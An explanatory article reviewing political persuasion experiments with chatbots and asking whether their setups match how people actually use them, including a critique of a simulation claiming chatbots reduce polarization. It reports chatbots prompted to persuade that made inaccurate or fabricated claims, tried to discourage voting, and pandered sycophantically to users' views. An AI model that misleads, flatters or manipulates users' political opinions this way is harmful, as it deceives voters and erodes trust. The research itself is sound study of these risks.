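# Do political persuasion tests of chatbots match how people use them?

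## What would it mean for a persuasion test to match real use?

In a political persuasion test, people discuss a political issue with a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and researchers measure whether their opinions change. Some researchers run these tests because they worry that a government or campaign could use chatbots to shift public opinion on a large scale. Others hope that chatbots might bring political opponents closer together. How well the results apply to ordinary life depends on how closely the test conversations resemble the ones people choose to have with chatbots.

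*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 UK crowd-workers, adults who do small online tasks for pay. A participant assigned the issue of immigration, for example, marks on a scale how far she agrees with some statements about it and types a few sentences explaining her view. A chatbot then spends about nine minutes trying to move her to a stance the researchers chose in advance, and she marks the scale again.

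Suppose a voter can't follow the wording of a ballot measure that would let the county borrow money for a reservoir, so he asks a chatbot what a yes vote would do. Two days later, he has decided against the measure and asks the same chatbot to draft a letter to his representative. Nobody told the chatbot to change his mind. It may still have done so, since any short explanation of the measure mentions some consequences and omits others, but he chose the subject and what to do with the answer.

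### The chatbot and its instructions

Whoever runs a chatbot can put a system prompt, a block of text that users usually don't see, before the conversation. The model processes it together with the user's messages, and different prompts can make the same model serve opposite purposes. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment in which a researcher named Walter had participants talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for six minutes about U.S. support for Ukraine. For the treatment group, Walter's prompt explained the task, gave guidance on style and listed arguments for more moderate views. For the control group, a different prompt made the same model a "confirming" chatbot.

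Prompts can also differ in how they tell a chatbot to persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a study in which models from four companies argued for immigration or against a higher minimum wage. One prompt asked the model to persuade the participant, while another told it to persuade using information.

In directed persuasion, someone other than the user instructs a chatbot to move the user towards a chosen stance. Default behaviour is what a chatbot does when nobody has instructed it to persuade. The voter with the reservoir bond encountered default behaviour, which can still influence people without being aimed at a chosen stance.

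### Measuring a change of opinion

Most of these tests are randomized survey experiments. Participants are randomly assigned to either a treatment group, which has the persuasive conversation, or a control group, which does not. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, the control groups watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page. Random assignment should make the groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences. If their opinions differ afterwards by more than chance would produce, the treatment is the likely cause.

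The persuasive effect is the average opinion in the treatment group minus the average opinion in the control group, in points on a scale from 0 to 100. If the people who talked to the chatbot average 58 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 8 points. That average could result from everyone moving 8 points, or from one person in five moving 40 and the rest not moving.

Persuasion and polarization are different things, and a chatbot can change one without the other. Issue polarization is how far apart people's positions on policy are. If one party's supporters average 70 on an immigration scale and the other's average 30, a chatbot that moved everyone up 8 points would have a persuasive effect of 8 points, but the gap would still be 40 points. Affective polarization is how much people dislike those on the other political side. It doesn't have to change with the policy gap, since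 two people can come to agree about immigration and still despise each other's party.

### Ecological validity

Ecological validity is how closely the situation in a study resembles the situation the researchers want to learn about. (Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who coined the term, used it more narrowly, for how well a perceptual cue predicts the thing a person is trying to perceive.) It differs from internal validity, which is whether the treatment caused the effect, and from generalizability across people, which is whether the finding would hold for people unlike the participants. Political scientists often use "external validity" to cover both people and settings, which makes it easy to assume that a representative sample is enough for a finding to generalize across both.

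In *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, Barabas and Jerit (2010) compared survey experiments on national samples with real events that delivered the same facts. In March 2007, they had a survey firm show 346 randomly chosen people a short passage saying that the trust fund for Medicare, the U.S. health program for older people, would run out in 2018. Another 163 did not see it. In April, the program's trustees made their real announcement, the news media covered it, and the firm went back to the people who had not read the passage. A second firm ran a parallel version, and a further study used a similar design with a new citizenship test in 2008.

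Reading the facts in a survey increased people's knowledge and changed their attitudes, but the real announcements had no discernible effect on the public as a whole. People likely to have seen the coverage did show effects, though these were smaller than in the surveys and sometimes went in the opposite direction. The survey experiments used random assignment, which gave strong evidence of cause, and national samples, which covered a wide range of people. Their weakness was the setting, because a survey puts the passage in front of everyone, while a news story has to compete for attention with the rest of the day.

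Studies in real settings can also mislead when they lack random assignment. Iyengar and Simon (2000), in *New Perspectives and Evidence on Political Communication and Campaign Effects*, recount a dispute over the 1992 U.S. election. In a national survey, people who remembered seeing a negative campaign advertisement were more likely to say they would vote, so attack ads seemed to increase turnout. But people who already mean to vote also pay more attention to advertisements. Once researchers allowed for that, those who remembered negative ads were less likely to intend to vote. Records of real chatbot conversations carry the same risk, since people who ask a chatbot about immigration may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their opinions.

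### Hovland's problem

The psychologist Carl Hovland described this difficulty in 1959, writing about films, radio and print. Experimenters who showed people a message and then measured their attitudes often found substantial change, while survey researchers who interviewed real audiences found that few people had changed. Hovland looked for the explanation in how each group had set up its research.

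One reason was that experimenters delivered the message to everyone in the room, including people who would never have sought it out. Outside experiments, people choose what to read and hear, and they lean towards what they already agree with, so a message mostly reaches people whose opinions have little room to move. Experimenters also tended to pick issues on which a message could plausibly change opinions, while surveys asked about votes and other commitments that people hold firmly. Finally, experimenters usually measured opinion soon after the message, while surveys often did so much later, when some of the effect had worn off.

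Weisenberg (1968), in *The Role of Expert and Peer Speakers in a Short Term Training Seminar*, cites Hovland's suggestion that a speaker's credibility may be different in a laboratory than outside it, where friends and family also influence the listener.

All of this applies to chatbots, though unevenly. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, and on average they stayed for seven, so the audience was less captive than Hovland's. The study used a politically balanced set of 707 issues, so it can't be accused of picking one convenient topic. That range doesn't show how firmly participants held their views, though, and it seems unlikely that many people have a settled opinion on most of the issues. The team also went back to people a month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

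When surveys and experiments disagree, the surveys may be the ones in error. Iyengar and Simon give reasons why surveys of real audiences miss effects that exist. One is that people are bad at remembering what they have seen. In one set of experiments on campaign advertising, more than half of those who had watched an advertisement could not recall it some 30 minutes later. A survey that sorts people by what they remember will put many of them in the wrong group, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Rival campaigns also cancel each other out, so two effective messages can leave average opinion unchanged. The memory problem may also affect the comparison by Barabas and Jerit, who relied on survey questions to identify people likely to have seen the coverage. Sorting errors could explain some of the gap they found, though it is hard to see how those errors alone would reverse the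 direction of an effect.

### What people can ask a chatbot to do

"Real use" covers several activities, and a test might match only one of them. The table sorts political conversations by what the user wants and gives an invented prompt for each type. The last column gives one way the reply could shift an opinion.

| Interaction type | Invented prompt | How the reply could shift an opinion |
|---|---|---|
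| Answering a stated position | "I think immigration is too high." | It argues against the view, or agrees with it |
| Seeking information | "What would Measure C change about water rates?" | It includes some facts and omits others |
| Seeking a recommendation | "Given what I've told you, how should I vote on Measure C?" | It names an option |
| User-directed advocacy | "Write a letter to my representative opposing Measure C." | It hands the user new arguments for a side already chosen |
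| Processing a document | "Summarize this 40-page housing bill." | It drops a clause the user would have cared about |
| Checking a claim | "Is it true that crime doubled under this mayor?" | It gives a verdict, right or wrong |

Real conversations mix these types. The voter moved from seeking information to user-directed advocacy within two days, and someone who asks for a summary may well argue with it. Usage logs, the records of real conversations that companies hold or researchers release, can show how common each type is.

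The crowd-worker's conversation belongs in the top row. A study is a stated-position test if a real or simulated user states a view on a set topic and the chatbot responds. People do sometimes offer chatbots an opinion unprompted, but this is only one of the six rows. In their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed the chatbot to push a particular stance.

### Where a test can depart from use

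The first difference is why each person started the conversation. The voter opened a chat because he needed something, while the crowd-worker opened one because it was the next step in the survey. Without the survey, she might never have discussed immigration with a chatbot.

Researchers usually pick the topic as well, which makes the conversations less lifelike but easier to compare. If participants chose for themselves, those who talked about immigration would differ from those who talked about wages even before the conversation began, and comparing the two conversations would be much harder.

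Who sets the goal probably matters most, so how well a test matches real use depends on the use. A test of directed persuasion is a fairly close match for a campaign that puts a persuasive chatbot on its website, because the campaign would set the goal much as the researchers did. It is a poor match for someone who asks a chatbot to write a letter for him, because he sets the goal himself. The conversation can also make him surer of the side he had already picked, and an experiment built to move people towards a stance the researchers chose isn't designed to measure that.

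Tests differ in whether people may leave the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues required two exchanges and allowed up to ten, while the survey in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* moved people on automatically after 500 seconds. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, a study of YouTube, includes a review of a decade of persuasion experiments in the journal PNAS, where the median exposure was 101 seconds. A nine-minute chat is long by that standard, so these experiments are not obviously too short. But a person using a chatbot at home can quit after one reply or return to the subject every week for a year.

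The hardest part of real use to reproduce is what happens after the conversation. A crowd-worker marks a scale and goes on to another task, whereas a voter may read the newspaper, argue with his sister, send the letter, or paste the chatbot's explanation into a group chat. Any of the six types of interaction can lead to such sharing, which exposes other people to a reply they never asked for. Influence may also build up slowly. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect than persuasion within one. Longer experiments can look for it, but they bring back some of the artificiality because participants have to talk to the chatbot on a schedule and know their messages are being logged, and only certain kinds of people volunteer for weeks of that.

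## How do persuasion experiments work, and what have they found?

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited their crowd-workers through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants first had to pass a short writing test. They then read a consent form, which mentioned that they might talk to an AI model, and answered some questions about themselves. Next, software randomly assigned each participant an issue, and they rated three statements about it and explained their view.

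The researchers then randomly assigned participants to a control group, a group that read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model, or a group that talked to one of 19 models. The models in these conversations were instructed to use one of eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories, packing the conversation with facts and evidence, or asking at length about the person's views before arguing. The most basic prompt was just an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. In some conversations, the model also received the participant's rating and written explanation so that it could tailor its arguments to that person.

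After the conversation she rated the statements again, explained any change in her view, answered questions about the chat and read a debriefing.

The team took its first ten stances from polls by the firm YouGov and favoured those with moderate public support, since a chatbot can't raise agreement much when nearly everyone already agrees. Hovland complained about this kind of selection. For the later conversations, the team used a much wider set of 697 stances. GPT-4o wrote about half of the candidates for that set, and the researchers removed unclear or irrelevant ones by hand.

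Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, used a similar procedure in real elections. In the United States in 2024, they randomly assigned 2,306 people to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or one that argued for Donald Trump. Half of the participants chose the policy issue that mattered most to them from a list of 19, and the other half chose the personal quality they most wanted in a candidate. They then wrote why it mattered and what they thought of the two candidates on it. The software pasted these answers into a ready-made first message, so every conversation began with the participant stating a position. Three rounds of conversation followed, and the chatbot searched the web when necessary.

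The team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and in Poland, with 2,118. It also ran one with about 500 people in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

### How far opinions moved

In the UK experiments, chatbots given a basic prompt had a persuasive effect of 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 points for those prompted to use facts and evidence. People who talked to GPT-4o ended up 2.9 points closer to the stance it argued for than people who read a message it had written. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points. These averages include people who already agreed with the chatbot. Across all conditions, the average effect was 9.4 points for everyone and 15.2 points for those who had disagreed at the start.

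The election experiments had no control group. Lin and colleagues instead compared people who had talked to chatbots supporting opposing candidates. On a scale from 0 for strong support of one candidate to 100 for strong support of the other, the two groups differed by 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. The Canadian and Polish figures come from the people who used the standard version of the chatbot, 766 in Canada and 523 in Poland. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved participants by about half the gap, roughly 1.5 points in the United States and 5 in the other two countries. The ten-point gaps in Canada and Poland are therefore a smaller effect than a ten-point difference from a control group in the UK.

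In all three countries the chatbots changed the preferences of opponents more than those of supporters, who had less room to move. Supporters became more likely to say they would vote. In the United States, the pro-Trump chatbot raised that figure by 2.6 points among Trump supporters, and the pro-Harris chatbot raised it by 2.4 points among Harris supporters. The American chatbots were also prompted to talk opponents out of voting, for instance by saying that a single vote makes no difference, but this had no detectable effect.

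One of the study's reviewers pointed out that a person who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded almost nothing. But the researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day, and some did switch. Americans who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who talked to the pro-Trump one. The corresponding differences in Canada and Poland ranged from about 6 to 10 percentage points. These are stated intentions, and the researchers debriefed people before election day to avoid influencing real votes.

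Views on the psychedelics measure were much easier to move. That experiment did have control groups, in which people talked to a chatbot about whether cats are better than dogs. Strong opponents who talked to a chatbot arguing for a yes vote finished 15 points more favourable than those in the control group, although with 99 people in that comparison, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. Among people with middling views, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for yes and those who talked to one arguing for no finished 23 points apart.

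The researchers think the results differed because Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and somewhat less about Harris, so a few more facts made little difference. That seems likely, and it matters when applying these results to ordinary life, because the large effects come from subjects people had heard little about.

About 84% of the American participants came back for a later survey. Roughly 34% of the immediate effect remained after 41 days, a difference of about one point between the two groups. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar share remaining after a month.

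### Chatbots against campaign videos

Campaigns already have ways of persuading people, so a chatbot adds to their power only if it works better than those. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* compares chatbots with existing methods. In August 2025, the study assigned 12,988 people to one of two issues, in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants or a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour. On the tuition issue, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued in favour, while others watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person doing so.

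This study measured the share of people who supported the policy afterwards, so its figures can't be compared with the point scales above. The video increased support for in-state tuition by 13.5 percentage points over the control group. The four chatbots increased it by an average of 20.3 percentage points, with Claude Sonnet 4 highest at 22.4 and Grok 4 lowest at 18.8. An earlier study in a similar setting, which used Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between chatbots and human-made persuasion.

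The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. The researchers instead used a figure from the earlier study, reweighted to match their new sample. By that estimate, the video would have moved 5.9% of people against the increase, compared with 13.6% for the chatbots.

Even where the video worked, some of the chatbot's advantage may come from people spending longer on the subject. The video lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation ran to seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot. The reason for the advantage hardly matters to a campaign if people will sit through the longer treatment, but outside a survey it is much easier to show someone a one-minute video than to get them to argue with a chatbot.

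A second experiment in November 2025, with 6,157 people, replaced most of the models with newer ones: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5, alongside Grok 4. The chatbot always argued against the view the participant had just given. Claude was again the most persuasive and Grok the least. These are the newest models in any of the experiments described here, and people now use later ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models tend to persuade better, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power behind them, which suggests that current models may do better still. But two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, so an ordinary update can matter more than a large increase in size.

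### Facts and false facts

The UK team used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in the team's conversations and compared its counts with those of professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Appealing to the listener's moral values and asking at length about her views, two strategies that persuasion researchers think well of, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

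In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts by instructing some chatbots to persuade without facts or evidence. These chatbots used metaphors about ships and gardens instead, and the gap between the two sides shrank from 10 points to about 4 in Canada and about 2 in Poland. But the prompt also banned rationality, counterevidence and critical thinking, which one reviewer called "extremely lobotomizing". The experiment shows that a chatbot persuades poorly without reasoned argument of any kind, and it can't separate the effect of facts from that of reasoning.

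Prompting a chatbot to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive, and a prompt that works on one company's model may fail on another's. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reused the information prompt from the UK experiments and found that it made no clear difference on average but made GPT-4.1 noticeably less persuasive. GPT-4.1 shifted 17.1% of people under the plain prompt and 12.7% under the information prompt.

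The prompt that asked for facts made the UK chatbots more persuasive, but it also made some of them less accurate. Another model used web search to check their claims, and 81% passed overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 78% under the other prompts and 62% under the fact prompt. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), a university press release, describes a trade-off in which the most persuasive arguments tend to be the least accurate. The falsehoods themselves do not appear to have made the arguments more persuasive. When the researchers instructed one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones did not persuade better either.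 The more likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce a lot of facts runs short of true ones.

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* says just below its headline that AIs persuade equally well when lying. The election experiments alone can't establish that, because the researchers didn't control how accurate each conversation was. They did find that the pro-Trump chatbot made more false statements than the pro-Harris one but was no more persuasive. Given this result and the fabrication test in the UK, it's fairly safe to say that lying gave these chatbots no advantage. However, people apparently didn't discount the false claims, so they may have come away believing some of them.

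### How contrived were the instructions?

*Nature* published the reviewers' reports on the election study and the authors' replies in a peer-review file titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. One anonymous reviewer objected that the persuasive instructions were "somewhat contrived" compared with what a political operative might try, because the authors had carefully crafted them. The American prompt instructed the model to be subtle, positive, respectful and fact-based, to use analogies and metaphors, and to begin by acknowledging the other person's views. It also included the participant's candidate preference, chance of voting and most important issue.

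In a signed review, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu of the University of Amsterdam raised a related problem. The authors had concluded that chatbots persuade through polite, factual argument, but the prompt had told the chatbots to be polite and factual. The reviewers wondered whether the study had mostly shown that models follow instructions.

In reply, the researchers added a version of the Polish experiment without the advice on how to persuade. The gap between the two sides was 1.8 points smaller than with the full prompt, which could easily be chance. Plausible values for the difference ran from 6.3 points smaller to 2.7 points larger, so this result alone doesn't rule out that the advice accounted for more than half of the effect. A second statistical test, which weighs the evidence for no difference against that for some difference, strongly favoured no difference. Without the advice,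 the chatbots argued in much the same way, except that they told fewer stories.

This is a reasonable answer to the reviewer, who had political operatives in mind. A campaign wouldn't need a clever prompt or have to worry about refusals, at least with the models in the 2026 benchmark's first experiment, which carried out the persuasive task in every conversation. But the shorter Polish prompt still told the model to make its partner lean towards a candidate, and still included the participant's profile. Removing advice about how to persuade is a much smaller change than removing the goal. The voter who asks what a reservoir bond would do is talking to a chatbot with no such goal, and the Polish experiment has no condition resembling his conversation.

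Hackenburg and colleagues instead tried to build the strongest persuader they could. They trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, had the chatbot draft a dozen or more replies at each turn, and sent only the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9. They estimated that a chatbot combining the features that worked best could reach 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. These numbers are useful to anyone worried about a determined propagandist, but they are a poor guide to a chatbot that nobody has tuned for persuasion.

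### What the researchers decided and what they left open

The table sets out who decided what in the three studies. The middle column covers the election experiments.

| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Random choice from 707 issues | A national election; participants picked an issue or, in half the U.S. sample, a personal quality | Random choice from two issues |
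| Chatbot's stance | Set in advance | Random choice of candidate | Set in advance, then (second experiment) always against the participant's view |
| Chatbot's goal | Persuade | Persuade, and in some cases raise or lower turnout | Persuade |
| Opening move | Participant explains her view in writing before the chat | Software turns the participant's written views into the first message | Participant gives a view on the policy before the chat (second experiment) |
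| Length | 2 to 10 turns | Three rounds | Up to 500 seconds |
| Payment | Fixed fee after two turns | Paid survey panels | Paid survey panel |
| Left to the participant | What to type, and whether to go past two turns | What to type, and which item to pick from the list | What to type |

In every study, participants chose their own words but controlled little else. The largest step towards real use was letting participants in the election experiments choose the issue. This may have made persuasion harder, since people tend to hold firm views on the issues they care about most. Participants could not expect the chatbot to go along if they tried to use the conversation for a different purpose. If someone had asked for a neutral summary of both candidates' tax plans, the chatbot would still have been instructed to favour one candidate.

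However, participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study stayed for seven turns on average, when two would have earned them the same fee. Money is a poor explanation for the extra turns, because each one took time that people could have spent on another paid task. Hackenburg and colleagues take the extra turns as a sign that people found the conversations engaging. To a degree they are, since bored workers with nothing to gain would mostly have left early.

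There are other reasons to stay, however. Crowd-workers need a good record to keep getting work, and a conscientious one may think that leaving after two turns looks careless. The writing test had already removed people who struggled or refused to write. Staying also takes little effort. In the 2026 benchmark, which recruited from the same website, the typical conversation also ran to seven turns, but the participant typed only 68 words in all, less than an eighth of what the chatbot wrote. Taking part seems to have been closer to reading than to arguing.

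The seven turns are mainly evidence about people who were already in a political conversation with a chatbot, and they can't show how many would have started one. The researchers say that perhaps the most important limit on their findings is doubt about whether people will sustain demanding political discussions outside a survey. A reviewer of the election study, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, made a similar point, that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments than those who wouldn't. According to the review file, the researchers accepted this and added a warning that getting voters to talk to such a chatbot would be a major challenge, especially the opponents on whom it works best.

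### Were participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted?

A demand effect occurs when participants guess what researchers are looking for and answer accordingly. These experiments make the guess easy because participants see the same scale before and after a chatbot argues for one side. They may move their answers a little out of politeness, or because they think they are supposed to. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, since each participant can work out the expected answer from what the chatbot says. The control group in Massachusetts doesn't solve the problem either, because a conversation about cats and dogs gives no hint of how to answer a question about psychedelics.

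It is unclear how much participants in the election study knew in advance. A summary in Nature Asia (2025), a site run by the journal's publisher, states that participants were aware the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the study's supplement, the researchers told American participants that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact and that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. They told them only in the debriefing that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them. Many must have worked this out during the conversation, which may be what the summary means.

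The neutral framing gave people less reason to think the researchers wanted them to change their minds, which should weaken demand effects. But people who believe a source is neutral also have less reason to be on guard, so the framing may have made the chatbot's arguments more persuasive than they would be on a campaign's website.

The best evidence that demand isn't the whole explanation comes from the chatbots that had to argue without facts. They promoted their candidate just as openly, so participants who wanted to please the researchers could tell equally well what to say. If that were the only reason people changed their answers, these chatbots should have done about as well as the others, but their effect was less than half as large. The UK experiments show a milder version of the same pattern, in which prompts that produced more information had larger effects.

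The gap that remained when the chatbot didn't use facts, about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland, gives a rough idea of how large a demand effect could be in those experiments. This is probably an overestimate, since a chatbot can presumably persuade some people without facts, for example with metaphors. But it could be too low if people feel more obliged to concede to a chatbot that has made good arguments.

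The follow-up surveys also count against a pure demand effect. At least a third of the change in opinion remained about a month later, when people answered without a chatbot and, in the UK experiments, after they had read a debriefing. A few may have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them to be consistent. But the same wish to be consistent would reduce the change measured on the day of the chat, because someone who has just given her view and defended it in writing may be reluctant to admit nine minutes later that a chatbot has changed it.

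## What is tested when chatbots are said to reduce polarization?

The experiments described so far tried to move people towards one side of an issue. The journalist John Burn-Murdoch made a more hopeful claim, that chatbots draw people on opposite sides closer together, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, 28 March 2026).

Burn-Murdoch tested how widely used chatbots shape conversations about politics and found that all of them steered people away from the most extreme positions. Grok moved people towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek moved them about equally strongly towards the centre-left. GPT would therefore move its typical user slightly left but move someone on the far left to the right. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism,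 which are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

Burn-Murdoch was interested in how chatbots affect their ordinary users. In that respect, his test is closer to real use than the experiments in which chatbots were told to persuade people, but his test had no human participants.

### A result built into the arithmetic

UnHerd (2026) published a critique a week later that describes the method. Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users. He gave half of them political views based on survey data and gave the other half none, then had them discuss a range of political subjects with each chatbot. The data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of American adults, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). To work out where a simulated user ended up, he averaged the user's initial opinion with the chatbot's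 response, with weights of 80% and 20%:

new position = 0.8 × user's initial position + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

Suppose one user starts at 10 on a scale from 0 to 100 and another at 90, a gap of 80 points. The table applies the formula to four invented chatbots.

| Chatbot's answers | User who began at 10 | User who began at 90 | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to both users | 18 | 82 | 64 |
| 95 to both users | 27 | 91 | 64 |
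| 25 to one, 75 to the other | 13 | 87 | 74 |
| 0 to one, 100 to the other | 8 | 92 | 84 |

A chatbot that gives both users the moderate answer of 50 shrinks the gap between them by a fifth, and so does one that gives both the extreme answer of 95. Under this formula, any chatbot that gives everyone the same answer will move people's positions closer together, because that answer makes up a fifth of each person's new position. The convergence is built into the formula, so it can't count as a finding. Burn-Murdoch did measure where each chatbot's answers fall on the scale, which is worth knowing.

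The 20% weight also fixes the size of the effect in advance. According to UnHerd, Burn-Murdoch justified it by citing the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, who instructed their chatbots to persuade. The weight roughly fits those experiments. Under the formula, someone at 25 who talks to a chatbot arguing for full agreement would move 15 points, and the people in the experiments who disagreed at the start moved 15.2 on average. But those people were talking to a chatbot that argued for a position. The experiments don't show that someone who asks for an ordinary explanation would move a fifth of the way towards whatever opinion it implies.

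### Chatbots that lean towards the user

In the last two rows of the table, the chatbot's answer depends on who is asking. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users, agree with them or supply support for their views. If a chatbot tells users on each side roughly what they want to hear, the gap between the two sides shrinks less. The gap grows if the chatbot's answers are more extreme than the users' own views.

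UnHerd's accusation that Burn-Murdoch completely ignored this problem is unfair. He reports a check in which the chatbots had information about the user's political leanings, and they still steered hardline partisans on both sides away from extreme beliefs on average. He also accounted for Democrats and Republicans tending to use different chatbots.

Another simulation seems to contradict him. *AI Pandering* (2026) used language models to play users with various ideologies, which they never stated outright, in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60% to 90% of conversations. They recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. They were most accommodating to the most extreme users.

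Both results could be right. A chatbot that would answer 50 to a stranger might answer 25 to a user at 10 and 75 to a user at 90. Each answer has shifted a long way towards the user but is still milder than the user's own view, so Burn-Murdoch's formula moves both users towards the middle. The disagreement is over how people respond to such answers. A user may move slightly towards the answer, as the formula assumes, or may take it as confirmation and become surer of her view. Simulated users can't settle this, because language models tend to be agreeable and it's unclear whether their replies reflect a change of belief.

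*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, raises a different doubt. Burn-Murdoch's charts put most Americans left of centre, with a large group at the far-left end. After an exchange with him on Bluesky, the blogger concluded that the data accentuated differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that the far-left end was more or less Barack Obama's position. If so, a chatbot that moves people away from that end is moving ordinary Democrats towards Republicans. That would still reduce issue polarization, but it is much less reassuring than moving people away from extreme views.

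### The technocratic argument

Burn-Murdoch presented his results as support for a theory that the philosopher Dan Williams set out in an essay on 3 March 2026. The theory's central claim, as quoted in Roper (2026), *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, is that language models are "a technocratising force" that gives influence back to experts.

According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya's summary of the essay, Williams thinks social media helped populists mainly by exposing voters to views that established institutions had excluded and by making it easier to organize around those views. He thinks chatbots have the opposite effect because their answers rely heavily on expert opinion. They may also convey it better than human experts, whom people often find condescending. Hvylya relates this to the journalist Walter Lippmann's proposal a century ago that "intelligence bureaus"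 assemble facts for citizens and officials. Williams accepts that sycophancy and personalization will bias what chatbots tell people, but he still expects chatbots to be more reliable than the sources people would use instead.

That comparison with the alternatives is the best part of the argument. Someone who asks a chatbot about vaccines instead of scrolling through posts about them may well end up better informed, even if the chatbot flatters him a little. But the argument depends on chatbots replacing social media, and people may use both. Burn-Murdoch's simulation doesn't test this because its users had no other source of information.

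From Arse to Elbow objects that expert opinion and moderate opinion differ. When news organizations gave airtime to climate sceptics for balance, the midpoint between the two sides moved further from expert opinion. Experts can also be wrong, and chatbots that repeat conventional wisdom will marginalize some fringe opinions that later turn out to be correct. The blogger also suspects that the companies' politics influence the answers, since Grok, like its owner, leans further right than its rivals.

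People can also move closer to experts without moving closer to each other. Suppose one party's supporters average 60 on some question, the other's average 30, and experts are at 80. If only the first group trusts the chatbot and moves to 80, the public as a whole moves closer to the experts, but the gap between the parties grows from 30 points to 50. Williams could therefore be right about technocracy even if chatbots increase issue polarization.

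### Arguing people towards the middle

Experiments with people don't need an assumed weight, because the participants report their own opinions before and after. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, by the economist Johannes Walter (2025), describes two trials, including the one on support for Ukraine mentioned earlier. In the Ukraine trial, in December 2024, 811 Americans chose a policy on a scale from 1, stopping all support, to 7, doing whatever it takes for Ukraine to win. Walter treated 4, keeping support at its current level, as the unpolarized answer and excluded everyone who initially chose it.

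He instructed GPT-4o to bring the others to 4 and gave it a separate list of fact-checked arguments for each side. One argument for people who wanted less aid was that the United States doesn't pay that much, about 0.35% of its GDP. One for people who wanted more was that the country pays a lot, about $175 billion. This is directed persuasion, as in the previous experiments, except that the direction depended on where the person started.

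Afterwards, 33% of the treatment group had moved closer to the middle, compared with 9% of the control group. The treatment group's average distance from the middle fell by 0.39 of a step more than the control group's, or about 6.5 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank by 15%. Walter describes the overall reduction as about 20 percentage points, but 62% of the treatment group gave the same answer as before.

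The effect was still statistically significant a month later, when 70% of the original participants took a follow-up survey. Walter used a different account name and redesigned the survey to make it look like an unrelated study. That makes a demand effect unlikely, so this is good evidence that some opinions really changed.

Affective polarization barely changed. People who had talked to the depolarizing chatbot said they understood their opponents better, but they didn't like them more or think the two sides shared more moral values. At the end, participants could copy a prewritten message to their representative in Congress, but too few did to allow a useful comparison between the groups.

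Walter calls the confirming chatbot in the control group neutral, although its prompt told it to leave people more confident in their stance. If it had pushed people towards the extremes, the treatment would have looked more effective than it was. It doesn't seem to have done so, since 7% of the control group moved away from the middle of the scale and 9% moved towards it. This is also evidence about sycophancy, as it suggests that six minutes of deliberate validation doesn't make people's positions much more extreme. Some people's views may still have hardened without the test detecting it, because those who began at 1 or 7 were already at the ends of the scale.

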